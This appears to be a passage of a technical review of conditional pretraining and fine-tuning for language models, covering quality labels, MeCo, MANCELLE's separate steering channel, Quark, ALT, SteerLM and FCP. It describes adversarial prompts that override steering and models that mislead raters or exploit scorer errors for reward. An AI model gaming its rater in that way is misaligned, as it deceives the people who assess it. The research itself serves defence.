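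The tags' own contribution is less certain. Attack success fell from 20.0% to about 8% with the tags, but part of the drop may come from Safe Beam Search. Inserting tags in 3% or 10% of positions worked less well than 5%. When the tags appeared only in instruction tuning, the researchers report an attack success rate of about 30%, and they conclude that the tags have to be in the pretraining data. But they say that this comparison model had standard pretraining, so it seems to have also lacked the rewritten texts, refusals and moral education. The fairest baselines are therefore 38.8% for tags added in instruction tuning and 20.0% for tags added in pretraining. Measured against these, both kinds of tag helped, and the pretraining tags helped somewhat more.

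### Larger tests in 2026

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, tested labels on models of 7.5 and 12 billion parameters at NVIDIA. Their labels describe broad quality, and the aim is a more capable model, not a less toxic one. A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rates each document for style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency. Training code converts the overall rating into one of five labels, from low to high, and puts the label before the document as ordinary text. In another version, the judge's written critique of one or two sentences replaces the label.

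They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, with labels on the mathematics and code documents only.

| Benchmark | Standard training | With quality labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MATH | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| MMLU | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| Overall average | 43.1 | 48.7 |

In this run a label also indicated that a document was about mathematics or code, much like one of CTRL's source codes, and this may explain some of the gain. It can't explain all of it, because labels still added 10.1 points on MATH and 9.2 on HumanEval when Cui and colleagues continued training an existing model on a mathematics or code corpus in which every document had a label. They also tried the same prefixes on the standard models, so the difference isn't just the effect of a helpful prompt.

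At this scale, models trained with labels performed about as well as models from standard training when the prompt had no label, so the gain depends on including the high-quality label in the prompt. Labels also raised the HumanEval score of a 12-billion-parameter model by up to 10.3 points, even though it had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. In supervised fine-tuning they added only about one to two points, probably because developers have already selected that data carefully.

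The judge uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so labelling a full corpus would add at least 13% to the compute for one pass with the 7.5-billion-parameter model. Cui and colleagues report reaching the same performance with up to 2.8 times less compute, even when they include the compute used for labelling. Larger corpora can be labelled too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers annotated 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text with concepts, chunk by chunk.

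Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, return to safety and the question of timing. They used Maini and colleagues' classifier to find harmful documents, kept them, and inserted a short comment at a random point in each. Each first-person comment judges the preceding text by a written set of values. They also added comments to an equal amount of harmless text, so that about 10% of all documents had one. A special token before each comment marks the speaker as the assistant, rather than marking the quality of the text. The same token introduces the assistant's answers after training.

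The models each had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One version had comments throughout pretraining, and another had the same comments only in the final stage. The same set of tokens counted towards the loss in both. This separates timing from the amount of feedback, which Korbak's experiment didn't do. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the version with comments throughout chose the risky option less often than the other. The gap was 19 percentage points, up from about 4 in a smaller experiment with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

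The version with late comments resisted attempts to obtain harmful answers at least as well as the version with early ones, and both resisted better than a model trained with the harmful documents filtered out. This test is the closest match to Korbak's test with hostile prompts, so the advantage of early labels in Korbak's test may have come mostly from having more labels.

These gains depend on the training that follows pretraining. When Minder and colleagues trained the assistant on ordinary answers that didn't match the voice in the comments, much of the benefit disappeared, so a developer who adopts the method has to change both stages of training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the more usual approach, used for another recent model. Beam's developers filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, trained a separate safety model with SFT and reinforcement learning,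 and used it as one of two teachers for the final model.

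## Control signals in a separate channel: MANCELLE

Korbak's good and bad tokens and SafeLM's harmfulness tag are in the same stream of text as users' messages, web pages and the model's own earlier replies. The other text also affects how the model continues, so it can weaken a control token's effect.

### How the context shifts a prediction

A pretrained model has learned from many kinds of text, usually with no label to say which kind a document is. Its prediction is in effect an average over the possibilities:

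$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\sum_f p(\text{next}\mid\text{context},f)\,p(f\mid\text{context}).$$

Here $f$ is the kind of text. The first factor is the probability of the next token in text of that kind, and the second is the probability the model assigns, given the context, to the text being of that kind. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the formula with a corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit text.

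Suppose an insult comes next 0.1% of the time on Wikipedia and 5% of the time on Reddit, and the context so far makes Reddit 10% likely. The model then gives an insult a probability of $0.9\times0.1\%+0.1\times5\%=0.59\%$. Now a user adds three chatty sentences, each four times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia. They multiply the odds of Reddit by $4^3=64$, from 1:9 to 64:9, which is a probability of 88%. The probability of an insult rises to 4.4%. If the developer could fix $f$ at Wikipedia, and the chatty sentences had no other effect, the probability of an insult would be 0.1% with or without them.

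This shift in belief is also useful. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same sum to explain how a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model can infer a pattern from biographies and complete "Marie Curie was" with a nationality. In their theory, the odds against the wrong patterns grow exponentially with the number of examples. A long hostile prompt can shift the model's belief in the same way.

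In principle, a control token at the start of a document determines the value of $f$. But in training the token nearly always agrees with the text, so the model can often predict well from the text alone. It also rarely sees the two conflict, so when a user's text later contradicts the token, the model may follow either one.

### Web addresses as labels: MeCo

The simplest way to give a model $f$ is to use an existing label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, which puts the domain name of each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training and computes the loss only on the document's tokens. The last 10% uses plain documents so that the model also works without the domain name.

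A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for standard training. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo used 33% less data. Without the final phase, a model that always had addresses in training averaged only 50.3 when tested without them.

Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same average, 56.7. The model therefore only has to learn which documents belong together, not what the domain names mean.

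Putting an address in the prompt, whether real or invented, also steers what the model generates. The model scored 60.9 on a test of common-sense questions when given the address of a trivia site, 54.7 when given no address, and 53.6 when given the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. When given Wikipedia's address, it was several times less likely to produce toxic output than the standard model without an address.

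The data saving is less certain than the steering, because Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, couldn't reproduce MeCo's gain using different data and a different test suite. They did find a saving when they included full URLs with 90% of the text throughout training. With five solved examples in the test prompts, their model performed as well after 60 billion tokens as a standard model did after 100 billion, but this advantage nearly vanished without the examples.

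Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, explain why prompt length matters. They trained small models on strings from 32 artificial grammars, with or without tokens labelling the grammar, then had the models complete strings without those tokens. Prompted with five symbols, the model trained without labels wrote a grammatical string 81% of the time, and the model trained with full labels never did. With 25 symbols, the two models scored 82% and 83%. Labels help a model predict text of a known kind but give it less practice at inferring the kind, which it has to do without a label.

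More detailed labels seem to help more. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (*Beyond URLs*, 2025) found no benefit from a quality score with only three levels. The same score given in tenths raised a benchmark average from 46.7 to 47.3. Putting a detailed description of topic and format after each document, so that the model had to predict it, raised the average by the same amount. MANCELLE uses detailed labels and also trains the model to predict them.

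### From internal features to 844 signals

Castillo and colleagues wanted a model that people could steer in many directions without choosing those directions before pretraining. They built two: MANCELLE-3B, with about 3 billion parameters, and MANCELLE-400M, with about 412 million. The name comes from one of the first cars with a steering wheel.

They took their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal activations into a list of numbers, only a few of which can be nonzero, and learns to reconstruct the activations from that list (*Position*, 2025). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) ran a language model over a large body of text, saved its activations at one layer and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. People could often interpret the resulting features.

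The existing autoencoder that Castillo and colleagues used has 65,536 features and works on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They reduced the features in three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewed each feature's description and examples. Together with a limit on how rare or common a feature could be, this left 16,261. In a manual check of 150 features, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time.
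2. The researchers grouped features with similar descriptions, which gave 1,714 clusters. An average passage still activated hundreds of them, most of them generic.
3. They chose the clusters that best covered the corpus while keeping at most 100 active in a passage. This left 844 units, which together contain 7,208 features.

MANCELLE labels the corpus by dividing each document into segments of 128 Gemma tokens and running Gemma on each segment separately. A unit counts as active if any of its features is active anywhere in the segment.

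Each segment's signal can mark a unit as present, mark it as absent or leave it out. The code draws two random numbers, each usually around a dozen and never more than 48. One sets how many of the most strongly active units to mark as present, and the other sets how many of the remaining units to mark as absent. The signal gives no information about units it leaves out, so the model learns to work with an incomplete description.

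### An encoder the text can't write to

The signal stays separate from the text. A separate network, the encoder, processes the units marked present or absent. The main network, the decoder, writes the text and takes in the encoder's output through cross-attention. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so text in the context cannot change how the encoder represents a given signal. While writing a segment, the decoder has access only to that segment's signal.

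In ordinary documents, the signal is often redundant, because an article about volcanoes usually continues with more about volcanoes. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut the corpus at 15% of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations between documents. The volcano article might now continue with advice on mortgages, and only the signal indicates this in advance. At these joins, the signal marks as absent the units that were strongly active in the original continuation but not in the new one, so here it marks volcanoes as absent and mortgages as present.

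The total loss has two parts:

$$L=L_{\text{next-token}}+0.1\,L_{\text{feature}}.$$

The first loss is the usual next-token loss, with the signal as an extra input. The second trains the decoder to predict which of the 844 units will be active in the next segment. This prediction is the belief about $f$ in the formula. Higuchi and colleagues found that labelled training neglects this belief. During generation there is no finished segment to label, so the model predicts a signal for each new segment and then writes the segment from it. To steer the model, a user replaces some or all of that prediction.

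### Why the model learns to use the signal

Let $C$ be the text so far, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ its signal. The split of the next-token loss into entropy and forward KL also holds when the model knows $C$ and $F$:

$$\text{average loss}=H(Y\mid C,F)+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid C,F)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid C,F)\big).$$

The KL term is zero for a perfect model, so the lowest possible loss is $H(Y\mid C,F)$, the uncertainty left once the model knows both the text and the signal. A model that ignores the signal can't do better than $H(Y\mid C)$. The difference is the mutual information,

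$$H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid C,F)=I(Y;F\mid C),$$

which is how much the signal adds to what the text already reveals. Any loss below $H(Y\mid C)$ must come from using the signal.

Suppose the signal only shows whether the next segment is about volcanoes or mortgages. If the context makes volcanoes 99% likely, using the signal lowers the loss by 0.056 on average. If the two topics are equally likely, it lowers the loss by $\log 2$, or 0.69, about 12 times as much. Splicing makes the next topic harder to guess from the text, so ignoring the signal raises the loss by more.

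The gain exists only in training, where the code computes the signal from text the model hasn't reached yet. At generation the model predicts the signal from the context, so the signal adds no information, and Castillo and colleagues say their method doesn't lower the loss during generation. Training still leaves the model with a decoder that depends on the signal.

The proof doesn't use the separate encoder, so it would apply equally to control tokens placed in the text. It also doesn't establish whether the model follows the text or the signal when they conflict, which requires an experiment.

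### Steering strength and quality

After pretraining, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 1.2 million conversations. In 29% of them, GPT-4.1 mini had written the assistant's reply around a concept unrelated to the question, so the model trained on answering a question while following an unrelated signal.

The MANCELLE paper tests two ways to set the control signal. One compares the units active in example texts that express a concept with those active in texts that don't. The other needs only a one-sentence description of the concept, which a small network converts into a signal. With either method, the user chooses how far to move from the model's own predictions towards the new signal.

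The tests used 100 concepts, with ten instructions for each. GPT-5.6 Luna scored each reply from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. When the signal was set to loans and mortgages, for example, MANCELLE-3B answered a question about the price of Kobe beef by discussing liquidity premiums and credit risk.

The closest baseline is Pythia-2.8B, which Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same conversations, excluding the steered ones. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is much stronger and was trained on over 10 trillion tokens, compared with about 500 billion for MANCELLE-3B. In the table, "add-on" means a small set of extra weights trained for each concept, and "steering vector" means a direction added to the model's activations.

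| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, signal from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| MANCELLE-3B, signal from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, add-on | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia, steering vector | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia trained on steered conversations, instruction | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
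| Pythia trained on steered conversations, list of units | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen, instruction in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Qwen, add-on | 1.03 | 1.94 | 1.57 |

MANCELLE-3B steers far more strongly than ordinary Pythia, except where the steering vector has destroyed Pythia's fluency. Its lead over a prompted Qwen is within the noise, and Qwen writes much better. Pythia steers most strongly of all after training on the steered conversations with the concept stated in the prompt. Castillo and colleagues point out that this comparison favours Pythia, because its instructions had the same form in training and in the test. Even so, a developer who only wants strong steering, and whose users are cooperative, can get it without special pretraining.

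A language model judge assigns the scores, and small differences mean little. In a check of 150 replies, people gave the same score as the judge 60% of the time for concept, 53% for instruction and 42% for fluency. Two people agreed at broadly similar rates. The scores also don't measure accuracy. In one steered reply, MANCELLE-3B wrote that Kobe beef usually comes from Argentina, and it made a similar mistake with almost no steering.

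The researchers steered the model away from a concept most effectively by reversing the concept's signal. Describing what to avoid could push the model towards the concept, apparently because the network that converts descriptions into signals responded to the topic but not the negation.

### Adversarial tests

Castillo and colleagues then tested whether someone who controls only the input could remove the steered concept while keeping the reply fluent. In one test, they searched automatically for text that did this. In another, they used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write such text.

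| Steering method | Concept score kept after the search | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, signal from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| MANCELLE-3B, signal from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia trained on steered conversations, instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia trained on steered conversations, list of units | 73% | 11 of 33 |
| Qwen, instruction in the prompt | 26% | – |

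A prompted Qwen loses most of its steering because the instruction and the attack arrive through the same input. Pythia trained on steered conversations does much better. After the automatic search, it still had a higher concept score than MANCELLE-3B (1.41 against 1.23) because it started with a higher score. Under a stronger attack, which used the model's weights to optimise the input, Pythia's score fell to 0.56, while MANCELLE-3B still scored 1.06.

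These results apply only to the maximum strength used in the adversarial tests, at which the chosen signal completely replaces the model's own signal predictions. At weaker settings, those predictions still affect the signal, and because they depend on the text, an attacker might influence it indirectly. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they expect such an attack to need access to the weights. Weaker settings also steer much less. At half strength the concept score was 0.37, not far above the 0.27 with no steering.

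The protection also covers only attacks through the input. An attacker who can change the model's activations weakens MANCELLE's steering about as much as they weaken other kinds of steering, and anyone who has the weights can supply a different signal.

### The matched model and the loss of ability

Pythia and Qwen differ from MANCELLE in data, architecture and length of training. For a closer comparison, Castillo and colleagues trained a 399-million-parameter model that has no encoder, using the same documents as MANCELLE-400M and nearly the same recipe. MANCELLE-400M reached a concept score of 1.51 with a fluency of 0.85. The comparison model's highest concept score without a collapse in fluency was 0.93, which required an add-on. After the attacks, MANCELLE-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and no method on the comparison model scored above 0.83. The two models kept about the same share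 of their starting scores, but the comparison model's steering was weak to begin with.

Splicing contributed less than its role in the design suggests. Training MANCELLE-400M on spliced documents increased the steering effect at full strength by 12%, but had little effect on robustness to the automatic search.

The matched models also reveal a cost. The third column below is a 286-million-parameter model with the same decoder as MANCELLE-400M but no encoder.

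| Benchmark | MANCELLE-400M | 399M comparison | 286M comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 23.4% | 35.8% | 37.4% |
| MMLU | 20.8% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| HumanEval | 1.2% | 10.4% | 11.0% |

MANCELLE-3B also scores below Pythia on most benchmarks. On MMLU, for example, it scores 35.0% and Pythia scores 38.6%. Castillo and colleagues attribute that gap to training on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. Repetition can't explain the larger gap here, since the comparison models trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. A smaller decoder can't explain it either, because the 286-million-parameter model has an identical decoder and does better.

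The model's poor predictions of its own signals may be part of the cause. Benchmark questions are often short, and Higuchi and colleagues found that models trained with labels are worst at inferring the kind of text when prompts are short. When Castillo and colleagues gave MANCELLE-3B the true signals instead, its overall benchmark score rose from 0.32 to 0.35, just above Pythia's 0.34. An older version, fine-tuned without self-predicted signals, reached 0.63 with the true ones. But true signals leak the answer, as Castillo and colleagues point out, so these scores overstate what better predictions could achieve. They report no such test for MANCELLE-400M.

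### Costs and limits

Labelling took between 5% and 10% of the compute for MANCELLE-3B, and the labelled data fills 2.7 terabytes when compressed. The share is this low only because the model was trained on the same text many times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much compute as the pretraining. Collecting web addresses, by comparison, takes no extra compute.

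None of the comparison models learned the same 844 units as ordinary tokens during pretraining, so the experiments can't show how much of the robustness comes from the separate encoder and how much from training on detailed labels from the start. The missing comparison matters because a developer could add tokens to an ordinary model without changing its architecture.

The concepts tested were subjects such as rental services and ecology. Staying on the subject of mortgages is a much easier goal to define than being honest or harmless, and it is unclear whether 844 units describing the content of web text can express honesty or harmlessness.

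The work is a preprint that no independent group has replicated, although Castillo and colleagues have released code, data and the final 3-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning was the only training after pretraining. Adding reinforcement learning could make the decoder rely less on the signal if ignoring it earned a higher reward.

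## Conditioning and reinforcement learning compared on language models

Korbak and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their comparison of pretraining methods, and MANCELLE had no reinforcement learning stage. Researchers have tested conditioning directly against a policy gradient in fine-tuning, where they have enough compute to train the same model both ways with the same scorer.

### A score in the prompt against PPO

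Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT. They collected about 100,000 answers, a third of them written by that model and the rest taken from existing datasets. A reward model scored every answer, and they rescaled the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then trained on this fixed set in three ways:

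- Filtering applies the next-token loss only to answers that score above average.
- Reward-weighted regression (RWR) uses all the answers and multiplies the loss on each by $e^{R/5}$, where $R$ is its score.
- Conditioning uses all the answers and writes each one's score before it as a number, in the style of Decision Transformer.

PPO trained on the prompts from the same set and generated its own answers. GPT-4 then rated each model's answers to 160 questions from two sets on a scale of 1 to 10. The last column gives the training time in hours on an A100 processor.

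| Method | Vicuna questions | MT-Bench | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.62 | 6.29 | – |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 52.5 |
| RWR | 5.93 | 5.31 | 89 |
| Conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 90 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 730 |

Conditioning and PPO scored about the same, averaging 7.06 and 7.02. A manual ranking of answers to 100 of the questions also put conditioning slightly ahead, but it was based only on richness, clarity and tone, not on whether the answers were true.

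RWR's weak results probably come from how its weighting was set. Most scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, where the weight rises only from 0.61 to 1.65. The model therefore still learned to imitate bad answers along with good ones, with no label to tell them apart. The conditioned model had such labels and benefited from training on the same bad answers.

The eightfold difference in compute depends partly on the software. Hu and colleagues describe their PPO system as an early version they hadn't optimised for speed. PPO also had to generate 100,000 answers, while the other methods generated a third as many and took the rest from datasets. Those datasets gave the conditioned model human-written answers that PPO didn't use at this stage, so the two methods differed in their data as well as their losses.

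### Quark: sorting a model's own samples

The conditioned model in that test learned from a fixed collection. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, let the model keep adding to the collection. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. The model continues the training prompts, and a scorer rates each continuation. After the first round, the model's context contains the token for the highest scores.
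2. The code adds the results to a pool, sorts the pool by score and divides it into five equal bins, each with its own token.
3. The model trains on every bin with the next-token loss, given that bin's token. A forward KL penalty keeps it near the original model.

Lu and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, provided both the reward and the evaluation. After training on 85,000 prompts, each model wrote 25 continuations of each of 10,000 test prompts. A larger model computed the perplexity, and a low value indicates fluent text. The last column is the number of distinct word pairs divided by the text's length.

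| Model | Average toxicity of the worst of 25 | Chance that any of 25 is toxic | Perplexity | Different word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 |

Quark did a little better than PPO and stayed more fluent. It was also better at changing the sentiment of a text. When a prompt was negative, 46.6% of Quark's continuations were positive, compared with 43.1% of PPO's. People who compared the detoxified texts picked each method's text as less toxic in 12% of pairs, but they more often judged Quark's text more fluent. On a second set of prompts, for stories, people rated Quark's text less toxic than PPO's. Lu and colleagues write that people rated Quark less toxic than every baseline on both sets, but on the first set it tied with PPO.

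The ablations are more informative than the small lead over PPO. On the validation set used for the ablations, the full method had a 3.5% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

When the samples came from the original GPT-2 in every round, the chance was 18.3%. The tokens alone can only select among text the original model already writes reasonably often, so most of the remaining improvement depended on fresh samples from the model as it improved.

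When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best bin, the chance fell to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92 and the measure of different word pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect the model overfit to a small set of texts. The four worse bins thus gave Quark more language to learn from, as the rude replies do for the company's model in the opening example.

### Words in place of reward tokens

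A new reward token has no meaning until training gives it one, but a language model has already learned a lot about the word "nontoxic" in pretraining. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) repeated the toxicity test with phrases from "very toxic" to "nontoxic" in place of the five tokens. Their method, ALT, lowered the average toxicity of the worst continuation to 0.082, compared with 0.148 for Quark's model when they measured it again.

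ALT's reported 62% reduction in toxicity compared with PPO is probably too large. Google changes the Perspective API over time, and this alone lowered Quark's score from 0.196 to 0.148 between the two papers. The PPO score of 0.218 comes from the older version of the API. If it had fallen in proportion, ALT's reduction would be about 50%.

In a second test, a 6-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and a frozen reward model scored the summaries. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with PPO's.

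| Method | Reward model score | Share of comparisons won against PPO | Average length in tokens | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.38 | – | 67.5 | 116,000 |
| Quark | 3.52 | 36% | 49.4 | 19,000 |
| ALT | 3.58 | 50% | 46.1 | 19,000 |

ALT matched PPO with about a sixth of the prompts, but it sampled far more summaries per prompt. It generated 96 for each prompt, about 1.8 million in total, and trained on ten of each 96. The table doesn't show whether ALT took less compute.

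Quark's results matter for the argument about safety because they are evidence that a conditioned model can also raise a learned score without producing better text. Its summaries scored higher than PPO's with the reward model but lost nearly two thirds of the comparisons. GPT-4's bias towards longer answers may be part of the reason, though ALT's summaries were even shorter and did about as well as PPO's.

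Other researchers let the user ask for several qualities at once. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, objected that RLHF builds in values that a user can't adjust afterwards, and usually reduces them to one number. In their method, a separate model rates each answer in the training data on several attributes. The language model then learns to write an answer given its ratings, and the user supplies the desired ratings at generation. *HelpSteer* (2023) applies this method to Llama 2 70B, using a 13-billion-parameter model to predict nine ratings.

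In the published comparison with RLHF, NVIDIA reports a score of 655.75 on the Vicuna questions for a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model and 612.75 for an RLHF version of LLaMA 30B. The two use different base models of different sizes, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method itself.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues compared conditioning on numbers and on words more closely, using a 2.8-billion-parameter chat model. GPT-3.5 put each answer in one of four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". ALT used the category's name as the condition, and an adaptation of SteerLM used a string of numbers with the same meaning. Conditioning on the names raised the number of very helpful answers by 49% and halved the number of harmful ones. The model conditioned on numbers became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for instance by refusing to answer.

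Castillo and colleagues found a similar result. Their SteerLM-style baseline, which listed attributes and their levels in the prompt, steered Pythia less strongly than a written instruction did after training on the same 361,018 conversations.

SteerLM's loss does not measure whether an answer has the requested ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a second version whose loss does. The first SteerLM model writes several answers to a prompt, the rating model estimates how well each one matches the requested ratings, and a KL loss moves the policy towards the distribution implied by those estimates. This brings back part of reinforcement learning, since the developer again samples answers from the model and scores them.

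### Written feedback against GRPO

A rating of 0.8 could mean that an answer is correct but repetitive, or concise but full of typing errors. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, conditioned on the reviewer's comment itself. Their feedback-conditional policy (FCP) trains in two stages:

1. The base model writes eight answers to each question. For questions with mixed results, GPT-5-nano comments on one correct answer and one incorrect answer. The model learns to write each answer given the question and the comment, with the ordinary next-token loss.
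2. The code draws a favourable comment from a pool and puts it before a new question. The model answers, GPT-5-nano comments on what it actually wrote, and the model trains on the answer together with the new comment. This stage repeats.

If a model conditioned on the comment "correct and concise" writes a muddled answer, it learns to associate that answer with the comment "muddled". The loss doesn't directly lower the probability of any answer.

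Luo and colleagues compared FCP with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5-nano gave a score with each comment, and GRPO used those scores as its reward. Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is next-token training on correct answers only. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions from other subjects.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
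| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| RFT | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| FCP, first stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| RFT, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

As with Quark, most of the gain in mathematics required new samples. The model peaked within about 30 steps of the second stage, or about 250,000 answers. The 0.3-point lead over the better scalar method in each column is too small to be meaningful, especially since using a smaller batch and one update instead of four lowered FCP's mathematics average by 3.4 points.

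The comparison fairly tests two uses of the same feedback. It doesn't show that FCP would match GRPO with rewards from a program that checks the answers, which is how developers normally train models on mathematics. FCP also relied on such checks to some extent, because Luo and colleagues used correctness to choose the questions and answers for the first stage.

Conditioning strongly affected the model's behaviour. On MATH-500, the first-stage model solved 68.5% of problems with a favourable comment in its context and 17.1% with a damning one. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of its answers contained code. Giving the same comments to Qwen's own chat model as instructions hardly changed its behaviour. Training on wrong answers therefore did little harm as long as each one was labelled.

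This approach works only if the comments are consistent. Abadal Lloret and colleagues also tried training on free-form comments that GPT-3.5 wrote about summaries. The trained model was no better than the one they started with, and they found cases where GPT-3.5 contradicted itself about the same summary. Luo and colleagues may have succeeded because GPT-5-nano is a much later model and mathematics is easier to judge. Even comments in the loose style of an ordinary user raised the base model's average score by 5.8 points, to 32.8. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of a different failure, in which a model trained to follow critiques also follows wrong ones.

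Across these tests, conditioning with repeated sampling performs about as well as PPO or GRPO. The evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests, because it comes mainly from Hu, Lu, Abadal Lloret, Luo and their colleagues, who were each proposing a conditioning method and tested models of at most 8 billion parameters. They also had less reason to tune reinforcement learning, which is sensitive to its settings. The large developers whose recipes Lambert describes use policy gradients. Conditioning's clearest practical advantages are its simple training code and the control it gives the user.

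### The argument from variety and restraint

Some alignment researchers prefer conditioning because they think that, even at equal quality, it produces a safer and more useful kind of model.

They argue that a policy gradient treats text as a series of actions to steer towards high scores, and that with a weak KL penalty it removes any variation that might lower the score. Conditioning instead trains the model to reproduce the range of texts that people rate highly. Someone who wants to choose among ten suggestions for an awkward paragraph needs that range.

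The other half of the argument is that the people or models that assign scores make mistakes. Reinforcement learning trains a model to get the highest score it can, even by misleading the rater. A developer who instead conditions on a high score that ordinary good answers often receive is asking for such answers.

Supporters also concede that conditioning has drawbacks. Predicting the whole distribution of answers at every score is harder than finding one good answer, so performance may suffer. A conditioned model exploits raters too, and does so more as the requested score becomes more extreme, because the highest-scoring answers include those that fooled the rater. Variety is also less useful in an agent that acts in the world than in a writing assistant.

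The tests give limited support to the claim about variety. Quark and PPO scored the same on measures of distinct word pairs and distinct three-word sequences. PPO had a KL penalty in that test, and word counts are a crude measure, since two texts can share few phrases and still make the same point. But a large advantage in variety would probably have shown up in the scores.

### Why the top tenth is a limit

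The claim about restraint has an exact form. Suppose a model gives output $y$ the probability $p(y)$, and a developer conditions on the output being in the top 10% by score. An ideal conditioned model gives

$$\pi(y)=\begin{cases}p(y)/0.1 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top }10\%\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Conditioning on the top 10% of outputs makes every output the model still produces ten times as likely, so $\pi(y)/p(y) = 10$ and the reverse KL from the original is exactly $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For the top 1%, the ratio is 100 and the KL is about 4.6 nats. If the label is noisy, meaning the same output is sometimes labeled good and sometimes not, these figures are upper bounds.

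The limit holds even if the scorer is wrong. If one answer in a million from the original model would cause serious harm, at most one in 100,000 from the conditioned model would, even if the scorer ranks harmful answers highest. Alignment researchers use the term "quantilizer" for an agent that chooses at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution.

A KL penalty gives no such guarantee for individual outputs, but it can produce a higher average score at the same distance from the original model. Suppose the original model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Conditioning on the top 10% and using a KL penalty with $\beta=0.466$ both give an optimum 2.3 nats from the original model, but the average score is 1.75 with conditioning and 2.15 with the KL penalty.

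Suppose the original model can also produce a single exploit, an output that it writes once in a billion times and that the scorer wrongly gives a 10. The exploit's weight under the KL formula is $10^{-9}\times e^{10/0.466}$, or about 2.1, while the weights of all the other outputs add up to 10. The exploit therefore makes up about 17% of what the policy writes, compared with at most one output in 100 million for the model conditioned on the top 10%.

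The restraint comes from the target distribution, not the training method. A developer can give a reward of 1 to every output in the top 10% and 0 to the rest, then use reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty. Dymetman proved that the optimum then approaches the same filtered distribution. Training may not reach that optimum, because policies can collapse. Next-token training on labelled text trains toward the target more directly, but a real network only approximates it, and no bound covers the error.

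The limit also applies only to each choice separately. If an agent picks ten actions in a row, each from the top tenth of what a person might do next, the sequence can be up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it would be from a person, so ten individually normal actions can add up to a plan that no person would follow.

### Scores beyond the data

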